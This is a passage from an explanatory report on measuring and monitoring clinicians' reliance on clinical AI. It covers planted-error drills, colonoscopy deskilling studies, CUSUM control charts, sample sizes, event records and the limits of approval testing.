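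The catch rates may have been somewhat higher than 19.8% and 45.5%, because a radiologist could reject the suggested category and still choose another wrong one. Even so, these are poor results for a test in which three in ten suggestions were wrong.

A low catch rate doesn't prove over-reliance in Hunter and colleagues' sense, because clinicians might have got the same cases wrong without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports clinicians' accuracy both with and without AI. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with its advice. They were deciding whether a diagnosis was present or absent, so 53% was also their catch rate. They accepted 47 of every 100 wrong recommendations, but would have made about 37 of those mistakes without AI, so only about ten were due to the AI.

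Some of the effect may not be specific to AI. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues described earlier, wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether the researchers labelled it as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A hospital whose clinicians catch few planted AI errors might therefore find that they catch similarly few errors in advice from colleagues.

Errors in AI-written drafts are harder to score than wrong categories. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. The researchers did not plant any errors, but an audit of 50 AI drafts found seven errors. In one, the AI described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this from their notes, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is too few to estimate a catch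 rate, but giving several clinicians the same faulty draft is a useful way to see how they differ.

The other six errors were omissions. When the physicians wrote notes for the same patients by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, so many of the omissions may not have mattered. Others could be serious, and *For the record*, a review of AI systems that write clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A drill that planted only false statements could therefore lead a hospital to overestimate how well its doctors check drafts.

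### Planted errors unlike real ones

People who design a test may also plant errors that are easier to spot than real ones. Automated checking provides some evidence of this. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), an AI that checked clinical notes for false statements scored 0.94 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.83 on a separate set that physicians had curated. Clinicians may not show the same gap. The paper also points out that each of its test notes contained exactly one planted error, whereas a real note can contain several. A doctor who finds one mistake may read on more carefully or assume she has found the only one.

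The hospital's choice of cases also matters, because an AI may often go wrong on cases that are hard for people too, such as a blurred scan or an unusual illness. Suppose clinicians working alone are right on 80% of ordinary cases but only 60% of those where the AI fails, and that they keep a right answer 75% of the time when the AI contradicts it. They will catch 60% of errors planted in ordinary cases but only 45% of real errors. The hospital would overestimate how many real errors its clinicians catch, although it could still detect a decline if the planted cases stayed equally difficult from year to year.

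One solution is to reuse errors the AI has made. A hospital that has confirmed 50 missed clots could show those scans, with their original grey markers, to radiologists who have never seen them. This would work until an update changed the kinds of error the AI makes. After that, the old errors would still show whether radiologists had changed, but not how well they would catch the new ones.

Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. If every planted error is a wrong drug dose, doctors will start checking doses and may check everything else less. They may warn each other when a drill is under way, or recognise an old scan. The email system in Hunter and colleagues' example could also reveal the test if it disabled the "send" button before the doctor had finished reading, so it should block the email only after she tries to send it. A hospital could check for this problem by comparing doctors'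 catch rate on planted errors with their catch rate on a sample of real ones. If only the rate for planted errors rises, the doctors have probably learned to recognise the tests.

### Live drills or simulations

The case for planting errors in live work is that people may behave differently when they know no patient is involved. A radiologist reading 40 test scans in a quiet room has no phone calls to answer and no queue of patients. She may also treat the session as an exam of her competence and check everything twice. She could then catch a much larger share of the errors in the test than at work, and her test results might stay high for years while her daily habits got worse.

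Planting errors in live work is acceptable only if the hospital can step in before anyone acts on them. A system can hold an email for as long as necessary, but a doctor may act on a report of an embolism within minutes, and if a drill hid a real clot, a delay could be fatal. Hunter and colleagues advise organisations to put safety ahead of realism where decisions are urgent or irreversible, and they rule out live drills for the control of nuclear weapons. In emergency medicine, adding an invented patient to the ordinary queue would keep most of the realism without giving false advice about a real one.

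Either kind of live test involves deception. A hospital can reduce this by telling staff in advance that drills are coming but not when, much as companies do with phishing tests. Doctors can then object or ask for limits beforehand. Drills that use real patients' cases are harder to justify, since the patients may never learn that the hospital deliberately gave their doctor false information. Drills could also reduce clinicians' trust in the AI, with good reason, because clinicians would know that the hospital sometimes makes it give false information.

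A hospital could use both methods, with simulations to collect enough errors for a precise estimate of the catch rate and a small number of invented patients to check whether the same clinicians behave similarly at work. If the two catch rates diverged over time, the simulation would no longer be a safe guide to ordinary practice.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Another way to test clinicians is to switch the AI off and see how well they do alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems analyse the video live and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

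Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then switched on automatically for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

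The clinicians' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

In KIOS's radio report *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI*, Johan Hulleman, who studies reliance on AI at Manchester University, raises three objections. He thinks that three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades, that differences between the patients could explain the fall, and that nobody knows how many growths there were to find.

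Age, the patient difference Hulleman mentions, can't explain much of the fall. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to cause a six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

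Other differences are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the researchers didn't record. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the 28.4% from before its introduction. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. Comparable clinics that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

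About two thirds of the overall fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women's high starting rate may partly have been luck, in which case it would have fallen anyway. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the two centres with the highest starting rates.

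Hulleman's point about the true number of growths also limits what we can conclude from the fall about patients. Doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, so they may have missed mainly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the margin of error allows for a fall of nearly half in the number found.

Hulleman's objection about time is weaker if the doctors had become less attentive, which could happen within weeks, than if they had lost a skill. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, suspects that doctors unconsciously wait for the box to appear. Hulleman's own research found that non-experts searched mammograms less well when they knew they could call up AI help by pressing a button. The Polish doctors had no such help on AI-free days, so this explanation only works if they carried the habit over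 from the days when they did.

### The Norwegian study

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than counting adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm.

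| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI again | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Did doctors still use AI on other days? | Yes | No | No |

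Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The apparent rise among inexperienced doctors, from 31.9% to 36.3%, nearly disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the procedures, because three of them did 25 or fewer in the last phase. The results are compatible with the experienced doctors' rate having fallen as low as about 23% or risen as high as about 31%. The study is therefore good evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but it could have missed a smaller loss.

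Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the difference. When the researchers measured unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less skilled, they might have recovered after some time without AI. This fits Hulleman's doubt that anyone could lose the skill itself in three months.

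But the studies also differ in other ways. If AI mainly made the Polish doctors miss very small adenomas, a study that counted only polyps of at least 5 mm would not have detected the same effect. The Norwegian trainees gained experience between the first and last phases, which were 17 months apart on average, and this could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who paid little attention to the AI were unlikely to become dependent on it. A change in patients may still explain part of the Polish fall.

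To test the timing explanation, researchers could have doctors who regularly use AI work without it for two months, starting on randomly chosen dates, and compare their detection rates in the first and last weeks. A low rate that soon recovered would suggest a lapse of attention, while one that stayed low would suggest lost skill.

### Unaided skill and reliance

As the earlier formula for the catch rate showed, clinicians who lose unaided skill catch fewer errors even if they respond to the AI as before. But a test without AI can't measure how they respond to it. Suppose one radiologist, working alone, is right on 90% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, but keeps her answer only half the time when the AI disagrees. Another is right on 60% of those cases and keeps his answer three quarters of the time. Both catch 45% of the AI's errors. A test without AI would make the first radiologist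 look much safer, and wouldn't show that she gives up half of her right answers when the AI disagrees. A hospital that ran both this test and a planted-error test, on equally difficult cases, could divide the catch rate by unaided accuracy to find out how often each radiologist kept a right answer.

The Polish study has the same limitation. It shows what doctors found when there were no boxes on the screen, but not whether they would have noticed an adenoma that a working AI had failed to mark. If they were waiting for the box, they would be most likely to miss those unmarked adenomas.

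In a letter published under the same title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals separately audit performance with and without AI, and that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off, either in routine work or in simulation. They don't regard every loss of practice as harmful, because doctors who spend less effort spotting growths may put that effort into inspecting more of the bowel. The loss becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them.

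Van de Sande and colleagues don't say how much unaided practice is enough, and neither colonoscopy study compared different amounts. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if AI caused the fall, that much practice didn't prevent it. A minimum set by the hospital would also be a poor test of individual doctors. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided colonoscopies, the margin of error for that rate is about nine percentage points, which is larger than the fall in Poland.

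## Detecting a change in reliance from a stream of cases

Override rates and catch rates vary from month to month even when clinicians' habits stay the same, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding when a change is too large to be chance. Repeating an ordinary significance test every month produces too many false alarms. If a hospital compares each month's override rate with a known normal rate and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. *Statistical process control*, a set of methods that factories developed to monitor production lines, keeps false alarms rare over a long series of checks.

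### Control charts and cumulative sums

A *control chart* plots each month's override rate between two limits, which the hospital calculates from a baseline period. If clinicians overrode a share p of recommendations in the baseline period, and now receive n recommendations a month, the usual limits are:

> limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose clinicians normally override 30% of 300 recommendations a month. The limits are then about 22% and 38%, and any month outside them sets off an alarm. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once in 27 years. But a hospital that kept 100 such charts, for different wards and AI systems, would get about four false alarms a year.

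The chart is good at detecting large, sudden changes. If the override rate drops to 20%, the chance of an alarm in the first month is 83%. If it drops only to 27.4%, the alarm takes about four years on average, because nearly every month stays within the limits.

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, finds small changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive months. To detect a fall, the hospital keeps a running total:

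> new total = old total + baseline rate − this month's rate − allowance (or 0, if the result is negative)

The allowance is usually half the change the hospital wants to detect. For a fall of 2.6 points, it would be 1.3 points, and the hospital might set the alarm at a total of 13. If the override rate drops to 27.4%, the total grows by an average of 1.3 points a month and reaches 13 in about ten months. If the rate stays at 30%, the allowance keeps bringing the total back to zero, and a false alarm occurs about once in 65 years. The CUSUM takes about two months to detect a sudden drop to 20%, so a hospital may want both charts.

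A higher alarm limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a change. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), a paper on networks of software agents, argues that this delay grows at most in proportion to the limit. In the example, raising the limit from 13 to 16 would cut the rate of false alarms to about a third and add about two months to the delay.

Both charts depend on an accurate baseline. If the hospital uses a single month of 300 recommendations, the measured rate could easily be 2.6 points too high. The CUSUM would then signal a fall after about ten months, even if clinicians' behaviour had not changed. A full year of data reduces the typical error to less than a point, which is small enough for the allowance to cover. But clinicians' habits may still be changing in the first year, so the hospital may have to wait before it has a usable baseline.

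Alarm limits that work in one place may also fail in another. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used CUSUM charts to look for growing differences in an AI's error rates between groups of simulated patients. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on the simulated cohort than on the disease the AI was predicting. They conclude that an alarm limit tuned on one cohort doesn't transfer to another. Real hospitals may differ from each other less or more than the simulated cohorts did, but each should test its limits on its own records.

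### Charts for faulty alerts

Hospitals have used these methods mainly to find faults in rule-based alerts. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) examined up to five years of records for 226 alert rules at an Oregon hospital. An expert looked at a graph of how often each alert had appeared and picked out 21 that seemed odd. The researchers confirmed that four were faulty, found an innocent explanation for eight and could not classify the other nine. Nobody had noticed the four faults before the study. One of these alerts prompted doctors to use a standard set of orders for enoxaparin, a blood thinner. It had appeared 60 to 100 times a month for years, then fewer than ten times a month after pharmacy staff updated a list of drugs.

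Control charts worked for 154 of the rules. The rest had no steady period to use as a baseline. Among those 154, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 alerts that had looked odd to the expert, plus 44 that had looked normal. Kassakian and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%, but these figures measure agreement with the expert's visual judgment, not success in finding faults. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts were confirmed faults, and the researchers lacked the resources to investigate the 44 that had looked normal.

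Many of the extra flags were probably false alarms, because the charts applied four tests at once. One test raised an alarm after eight points in a row on the same side of the average. Each rule had about 37 months of data on average, long enough for more than one in ten healthy rules to fail this test by chance.

More elaborate methods also miss some faults. In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six statistical models on four alerts with known faults at a Boston hospital. Five models found the faults in the alerts about lead tests for children and pneumococcal vaccination. Only the sixth found the fault in an alert about thyroid tests for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. The abstract doesn't report that any model found the fault in the fourth alert, about aspirin. A hospital that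 relied on any one of these models would therefore have missed at least one known fault.

Small changes are difficult to detect quickly, even with a method designed for the data. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht adjust daily alert counts for the weekly drop caused by fewer weekend visits, then look for a change within the last 14 days. Their method detected a simulated doubling of alerts much faster than random guessing, but did only slightly better than guessing when alerts rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth. A fall in the override rate from 30% to 25% is also a fall of one sixth, so a hospital shouldn't expect to notice it within two weeks.

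These studies tracked how often alerts appeared, not how clinicians responded. A hospital that monitors reliance still needs to track both, because a faulty alert can change the override rate. Suppose clinicians override 800 of 1,000 alerts a month and always accept one alert that appears 100 times. If a fault silences that alert, the override rate rises from 80% to 89%, although nobody has changed their habits. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults often last a long time and that missing alerts are especially hard to detect.

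### When the advice changes the outcome

Monitoring an AI's accuracy is harder when treatment prevents the outcome the AI predicted, as in the earlier heart attack example. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) therefore tracks only patients who did not receive the extra treatment, because the AI's warning did not change their outcomes.

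The untreated patients are mostly those the AI considered low-risk, so its overall accuracy among them can change just because doctors start treating more people. Feng and colleagues avoid this by comparing patients with the same predicted risk. If the AI gives 200 untreated patients a 30% risk, about 60 should have the complication, however many other patients the doctors treated. This comparison is valid if doctors decide whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded information. It can also work if they use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

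Their CUSUM sets its limits by repeatedly simulating the outcomes that would occur if the AI's accuracy had not changed. They aimed for a 10% chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The actual chance was higher when the baseline period was short and fell to 10% as the baseline got longer.

They also simulated how clinicians' trust affects the delay before an alarm. In the over-trust scenario, doctors treated nearly every patient whose AI-predicted risk was above 50% and almost nobody else. If the AI's accuracy deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, over-trust made the delay much longer, because few of those patients were left untreated to reveal the problem. If accuracy deteriorated equally for high- and low-risk patients, trust made little difference. Over-reliance can therefore hide the errors that would give clinicians reason to rely on the AI less.

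A change in clinicians' habits can hide a change in the AI. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, doctors began to give more weight to unrecorded information just as the AI deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the deterioration dropped by 30%. The researchers think such exact timing is unlikely, but doctors who notice that an AI is failing may well soon start trusting their own judgement more.

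### How many cases a hospital needs

A hospital that wants to compare two periods should first work out how many cases it needs. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the *power* of the test) with a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting changes in either direction. If the rate is p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second, and p is their average, the formula is:

> cases per period = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

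Detecting a fall in the override rate from 30% to 20% takes about 294 recommendations in each period. A busy department might collect that many in a few weeks, but the catch rate is a better guide to reliance than the override rate.

Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% takes about 97 wrong recommendations per period. If 5% of the AI's advice is wrong, the hospital needs about 1,940 cases per period to find 97 errors, and it must identify every error. If it reviews only a sample of accepted recommendations, it will need more cases.

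These figures assume that each decision is independent of the others. In practice, some clinicians are better at catching errors, so 20 decisions by one person provide less information than 20 decisions by different people. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one clinician's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different clinicians' decisions) to 1 (identical). With an average catch rate of 60%, a correlation of 0.1 means that clinicians' true catch rates typically differ from the average by about 15 points. If each clinician sees m wrong recommendations per period, and different clinicians work in each period, the required number of cases increases by a factor of:

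> 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

If each clinician receives 20 wrong recommendations and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the hospital needs about 281 wrong recommendations, or 5,600 cases, in each period. The embolism platform described earlier produced results for almost 11,000 scans a year. A health system of that size would need about six months of data for each period, even if it could identify every error.

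Spreading the cases over more clinicians reduces the number needed. If each clinician sees only five wrong recommendations, the factor is 1.4, and about 2,700 cases from 27 clinicians are enough.

Following the same clinicians usually helps more, because a clinician who catches more errors than her colleagues does so in both periods, and the difference cancels out. How much of it cancels depends on how closely clinicians' true catch rates in the first period correlate with those in the second. The factor becomes:

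> 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation − m × intraclass correlation × correlation between periods

| Clinicians in the two periods | Factor | Wrong recommendations per period | Cases per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differences between clinicians | 1.0 | 97 | 1,940 |
| Different clinicians | 2.9 | 281 | 5,600 |
| Same clinicians, correlation between periods 0.5 | 1.9 | 184 | 3,700 |
| Same clinicians, correlation between periods 0.8 | 1.3 | 126 | 2,500 |
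| Same clinicians, correlation between periods 1.0 | 0.9 | 87 | 1,750 |

The last row is optimistic. At 20 errors each, 87 errors would come from only four or five clinicians, too few to represent the rest of the staff. The formula is also less reliable for such small groups. If some clinicians improve while others get worse, the correlation between periods falls and the hospital needs more cases.

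### Separating changes in the system, patients and clinicians

A chart can show that the override rate has changed, but not why. One way to find the cause is to hold some factors constant and see whether the change remains.

| Test | If the AI has changed | If the patients have changed | If the clinicians have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the current AI on a fixed set of old cases | Its recommendations differ | They stay the same | They stay the same |
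| Compare this year's patients with last year's | No difference | The mix differs | No difference |
| Show clinicians old cases with the original advice | Their responses stay the same | They stay the same | Their responses differ |

The hospital should calculate override rates separately for each version of the AI and start a new baseline after every update. Version numbers need to cover settings as well as software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of an AI judge, a model that grades another AI's output. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a hospital used that judge to find wrong recommendations, the same change could drastically alter the hospital's measured catch rate. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge regularly re-score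 a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled.

An AI system's quality can change even when its version stays the same. Feng and colleagues applied their chart to a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the calculator had not changed. A version that they continually retrained stayed accurate, but frequent retraining makes reliance harder to track because clinicians never respond to the same system for long.

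To adjust for a changing mix of patients, the hospital can calculate what the override rate would have been with the original mix. Suppose clinicians override 20% of alerts for emergency patients and 50% for outpatients. If the share of outpatients rises from 20% to 50%, the overall override rate rises from 26% to 35%, although the rate in each group is unchanged. Weighting the later rates by the original mix gives 26% again. To adjust for more than a few patient characteristics, the hospital can fit a statistical model to cases from the baseline period, use it to predict the chance of an override in each new case, and feed the difference between actual and predicted overrides into a CUSUM.

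This adjustment works only for characteristics that the hospital records, and they should be recorded before the clinician sees the AI's advice. If clinicians start describing symptoms as more serious because of an alert, adjusting for those descriptions could remove part of the change in reliance the hospital is trying to measure.

Following the same clinicians over time rules out staff turnover as an explanation for a change in reliance. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, a study of medication alerts, excluded doctors who received fewer than 60 alerts or used the alerts for less than 18 months. However, doctors who stay may differ from those who leave, and new staff may be the most likely to over-rely on an AI. A hospital could report continuing and new staff separately.

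A randomised comparison, like the shadow group in Nairobi, is the best protection against explanations that nobody has thought of. Feng and colleagues mention proposals to give some randomly chosen patients no AI recommendation when this is ethical. The AI could still analyse these cases in shadow mode. Suppose disagreement with the AI falls from 15% to 10% when clinicians see its advice. If disagreement also falls from 25% to 20% when the advice is hidden, the AI or the patients have probably changed. If it instead stays at 25%, clinicians have probably become more likely to follow the advice they see.

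If clinicians lose skill through using the AI, how they disagree with its hidden results will also change, so the hospital needs to check some of these cases against a reference standard. A small group of hidden cases also gives imprecise results. If a health system with 10,800 scans a year hid the AI's result for one scan in 20, the margin of error for a year-to-year change in disagreement would be about five percentage points. Hiding more results would reduce this margin, but it would deny more patients any benefit the AI provides.

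### Flat averages

The average can stay the same while individual clinicians change a lot. Suppose 20 clinicians each catch 60% of the AI's errors. A year later, ten catch 80% and ten catch 40%. The average is still 60%, but the second group's patients are now three times as likely as the first group's to have an AI error accepted. The embolism study showed signs of a similar split. The typical radiologist came to reject almost no alerts, while the most sceptical rejected about half.

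To find out whether clinicians have diverged, the hospital can compare the spread of their catch rates with the spread it would expect by chance. If all 20 clinicians have a true catch rate of 60% and each sees 20 errors, the standard deviation of their measured rates should be about 11 points. If half have moved to 80% and half to 40%, it will be about 22 points. The average true rate is 60% in both cases, so the split would show up in a chart of the spread but not in a chart of the average.

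Opposite changes can also cancel out within one clinician's work. She might check orange alerts more carefully and grey markers less carefully, or trust the AI less for outpatients and more for emergency patients. Separate charts for each group of cases would show these changes, but every extra chart adds false alarms. A hospital could choose a few groups in advance, such as positive and negative results, and treat a change in any other group as a reason to collect more data.

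*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams look for clusters of overrides and work out whether they reflect chance or a real change. It suggests weekly or monthly reviews, with extra ones after incidents, sudden changes in performance or software updates. Few hospitals may be ready for this. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guidance, *AI Monitoring*, says that most organisations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews.

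### Does an override rate under 5% mean over-reliance?

Clinicians who never make a mistake override the AI exactly as often as it is wrong, so a fixed threshold for the override rate is unreliable, though it would be much simpler than any of these methods. For example, a hospital that treats a rate under 5% as a sign that clinicians have stopped checking the AI would wrongly flag these clinicians if the AI were wrong in fewer than 5% of cases.

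| | Clinicians who make no mistakes | Clinicians who miss most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 97% | 80% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 30% |
| False override rate | 0% | 5% |
| Override rate | 3% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, per 1,000 cases | 0 | 140 |
| Does the 5% rule raise an alarm? | Yes | No |

The rule gets both cases backwards. It would also raise an alarm about good radiologists reading scans with grey markers. In the earlier embolism detector example, only 3% of grey markers were wrong, so a radiologist who overrode 5% of them would be overriding some correct ones.

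Chance also causes problems when the rule applies to individual clinicians. A clinician who overrides 8% of recommendations in the long run and sees 40 a month will fall below 5% in about two months a year.

A low override rate is informative if the hospital knows how often the AI is wrong. Clinicians can't catch more errors than they make overrides, so:

> catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of wrong advice

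If 20% of the AI's advice is wrong and clinicians override 5% of it, they catch at most a quarter of the errors, which is strong evidence of over-reliance. If only 2% is wrong, clinicians with the same override rate could be catching anywhere from none to all of the errors. The threshold should therefore depend on the AI's error rate, which the hospital has to estimate and keep updating.

Published frameworks interpret very low override rates in opposite ways. *ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for AI that coordinates care, monitors agreement between an "actor" that proposes actions and a "critic" that reviews them. Near-zero rejection triggers an immediate review, and an alarm goes off if approval reaches 100% without a recent change in policy. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes using clinicians' overrides to train AI, treats falling override rates as a goal. By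 its criteria, the system is close to success when more and less capable clinicians override at the same low rate. But this would also happen if they all stopped checking the AI's output.

A review like ClinGuard's is reasonable as long as the hospital treats the low rate as a reason to look for missed errors, not as proof of them. IHI recommends setting thresholds that trigger a formal re-evaluation of an AI tool, but doesn't propose one for overrides. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of hospital technology, warns against relying on a single override rate. It suggests also monitoring how many alerts people receive, how quickly they respond, why they override and what happens to patients.

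### The minimum event record

None of these analyses is possible unless the hospital saves the right information when the clinician makes the decision. At a minimum, it should record the following for every case that the AI analyses:

| What to record | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, including settings and instructions | To separate changes in the AI from changes in clinicians |
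| The AI's output and confidence | To calculate rates for each type of output and find cases where errors are more likely |
| When the output appeared and when the clinician opened the case | To tell whether the clinician could have seen the advice before deciding |
| The clinician's first judgement, if the hospital asks for one | To separate unaided skill from the response to advice |
| The final action and its time | To identify overrides |
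| The reason for an override, if the clinician gives one | To help reviewers understand the decision |
| The later reference standard, if there is one, and why the hospital checked the case | To calculate the catch rate and false override rate without bias from selective checking |

The record also needs a code for the clinician and basic facts about the patient and setting. Otherwise the hospital can't follow the same clinicians over time or adjust for case mix.

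Much of this is practical to collect. The system at Penda, a Kenyan clinic company, let managers see the AI's inputs, its red, yellow or green results and the clinician's final notes for more than 8,000 AI checks a day. The final action should be recorded as what happened to the patient, not the first button the clinician pressed. The first click can mislead, as it did when doctors in Hokkaido cancelled an order and then entered it again.

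The hospital also needs to record cases without an alert, because otherwise the AI's misses go unlogged, as Karraz and Shahin describe. If it saves only alerts, it can study how clinicians respond to false alarms but not whether they catch the misses.

In *Adoption Telemetry*, Young (2026) makes a similar point about people. Under his scheme for measuring how companies use AI, employees who never open the tool don't appear in its log, so the company has to compare the log with a list of everyone who has access. He also argues that companies should report results only for groups, because scoring individuals would turn the system into surveillance and make the data less reliable. A clinician who knows that her manager sees her override rate might start overriding a few harmless recommendations to look vigilant. But a hospital can't detect that clinicians' habits are diverging unless it links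 each clinician's decisions over time. It could replace names with codes, let only analysts see the linked records, and give managers results for groups. It would then need a separate procedure for a clinician whose record suggests that patients are in danger.

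## What approval tests, and what is checked afterwards

Most of the evidence behind an approval dates from before clinicians have much experience with the system. It can come from tests of the model alone, studies in which clinicians read cases with the model's help, and usability tests.

To test the model alone, the manufacturer runs it on stored cases with known answers and calculates its sensitivity and specificity. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that such retrospective tests, or fixed benchmarks, are the main evaluation for many AI devices. Triage software such as the embolism platform can usually get US clearance without a study of how radiologists respond to it. Tests of the model alone can't measure reliance, because no clinician acts on the output.

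In a *reader study*, a group of clinicians reads the same cases with and without the AI, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The manufacturer then compares their accuracy in the two conditions. If 15 readers see 200 cases and the AI is wrong on 20, they make 300 decisions about wrong advice, which is enough for a useful estimate of the group's catch rate. But manufacturers mainly report whether average accuracy improved, which can happen even if the catch rate is low. Reader studies are also artificial in the same ways as the experiments described earlier, and the readers have often used the system only in a short training session.

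A *usability test* checks whether people can use the system without dangerous mistakes, such as overlooking an alert or misreading a heat map. FDA guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. That is enough to find common problems but not to measure reliance. Even if all 15 rejected a planted wrong recommendation, as many as 18% of users might accept it.

### The argument against a single test

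The case against single-point certification can be set out in four steps:

1. How clinicians rely on a system depends on their experience with it, their workload and how often it has been right.
2. All of these change after approval.
3. An approval test measures reliance only under the conditions at the time.
4. A result from the first weeks therefore need not hold later.

Clinicians' experience and workload change over time, but the evidence that these changes affect reliance is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them per visit, but not when they had more patients. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, radiologists barely changed how they used the AI after seeing its track record.

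Clinicians' reliance on the AI won't necessarily get worse after approval, and they may learn to use the system better than they did in the approval study. But if it does get worse, the harm could be large enough to matter. An AI that reads 10,800 scans a year and is wrong on 5% of them makes 540 errors. If clinicians went from catching 60% of those errors to catching 40%, they would accept 108 more each year, and the evidence in the approval file would stay the same.

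Clinicians' habits may settle after approval. The average rejection rate for embolism alerts levelled off after about two years, so a hospital might need only one more test at that point. This would cost much less than permanent monitoring, but the approval test alone would still not be enough. A stable average can also hide some clinicians rejecting more alerts while others reject fewer, and an update or an influx of new staff could change habits again.

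They can also reply that approval can carry conditions, such as a duty to report follow-up data. Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* proposes a way to make such conditions explicit. The developer promises, for example, that the model's stated probabilities will match what happens to patients. The developer and the hospital agree on what evidence would show this, who will check it, and what result would count as a breach, which could lead the hospital to suspend the system. Kelly's metrics describe the model, but a hospital could add a condition about the model's users, such as a minimum catch rate.

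Kelly's example of a breach is a statistically significant rise in the model's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated probabilities and actual outcomes. A similar rule for catch rates would favour hospitals that collect little data. If a hospital finds only 20 AI errors a year and its catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, the drop has about a one in four chance of being statistically significant. A stricter condition would require the hospital to show that its catch rate was above the minimum, so too little data would count as a failure.

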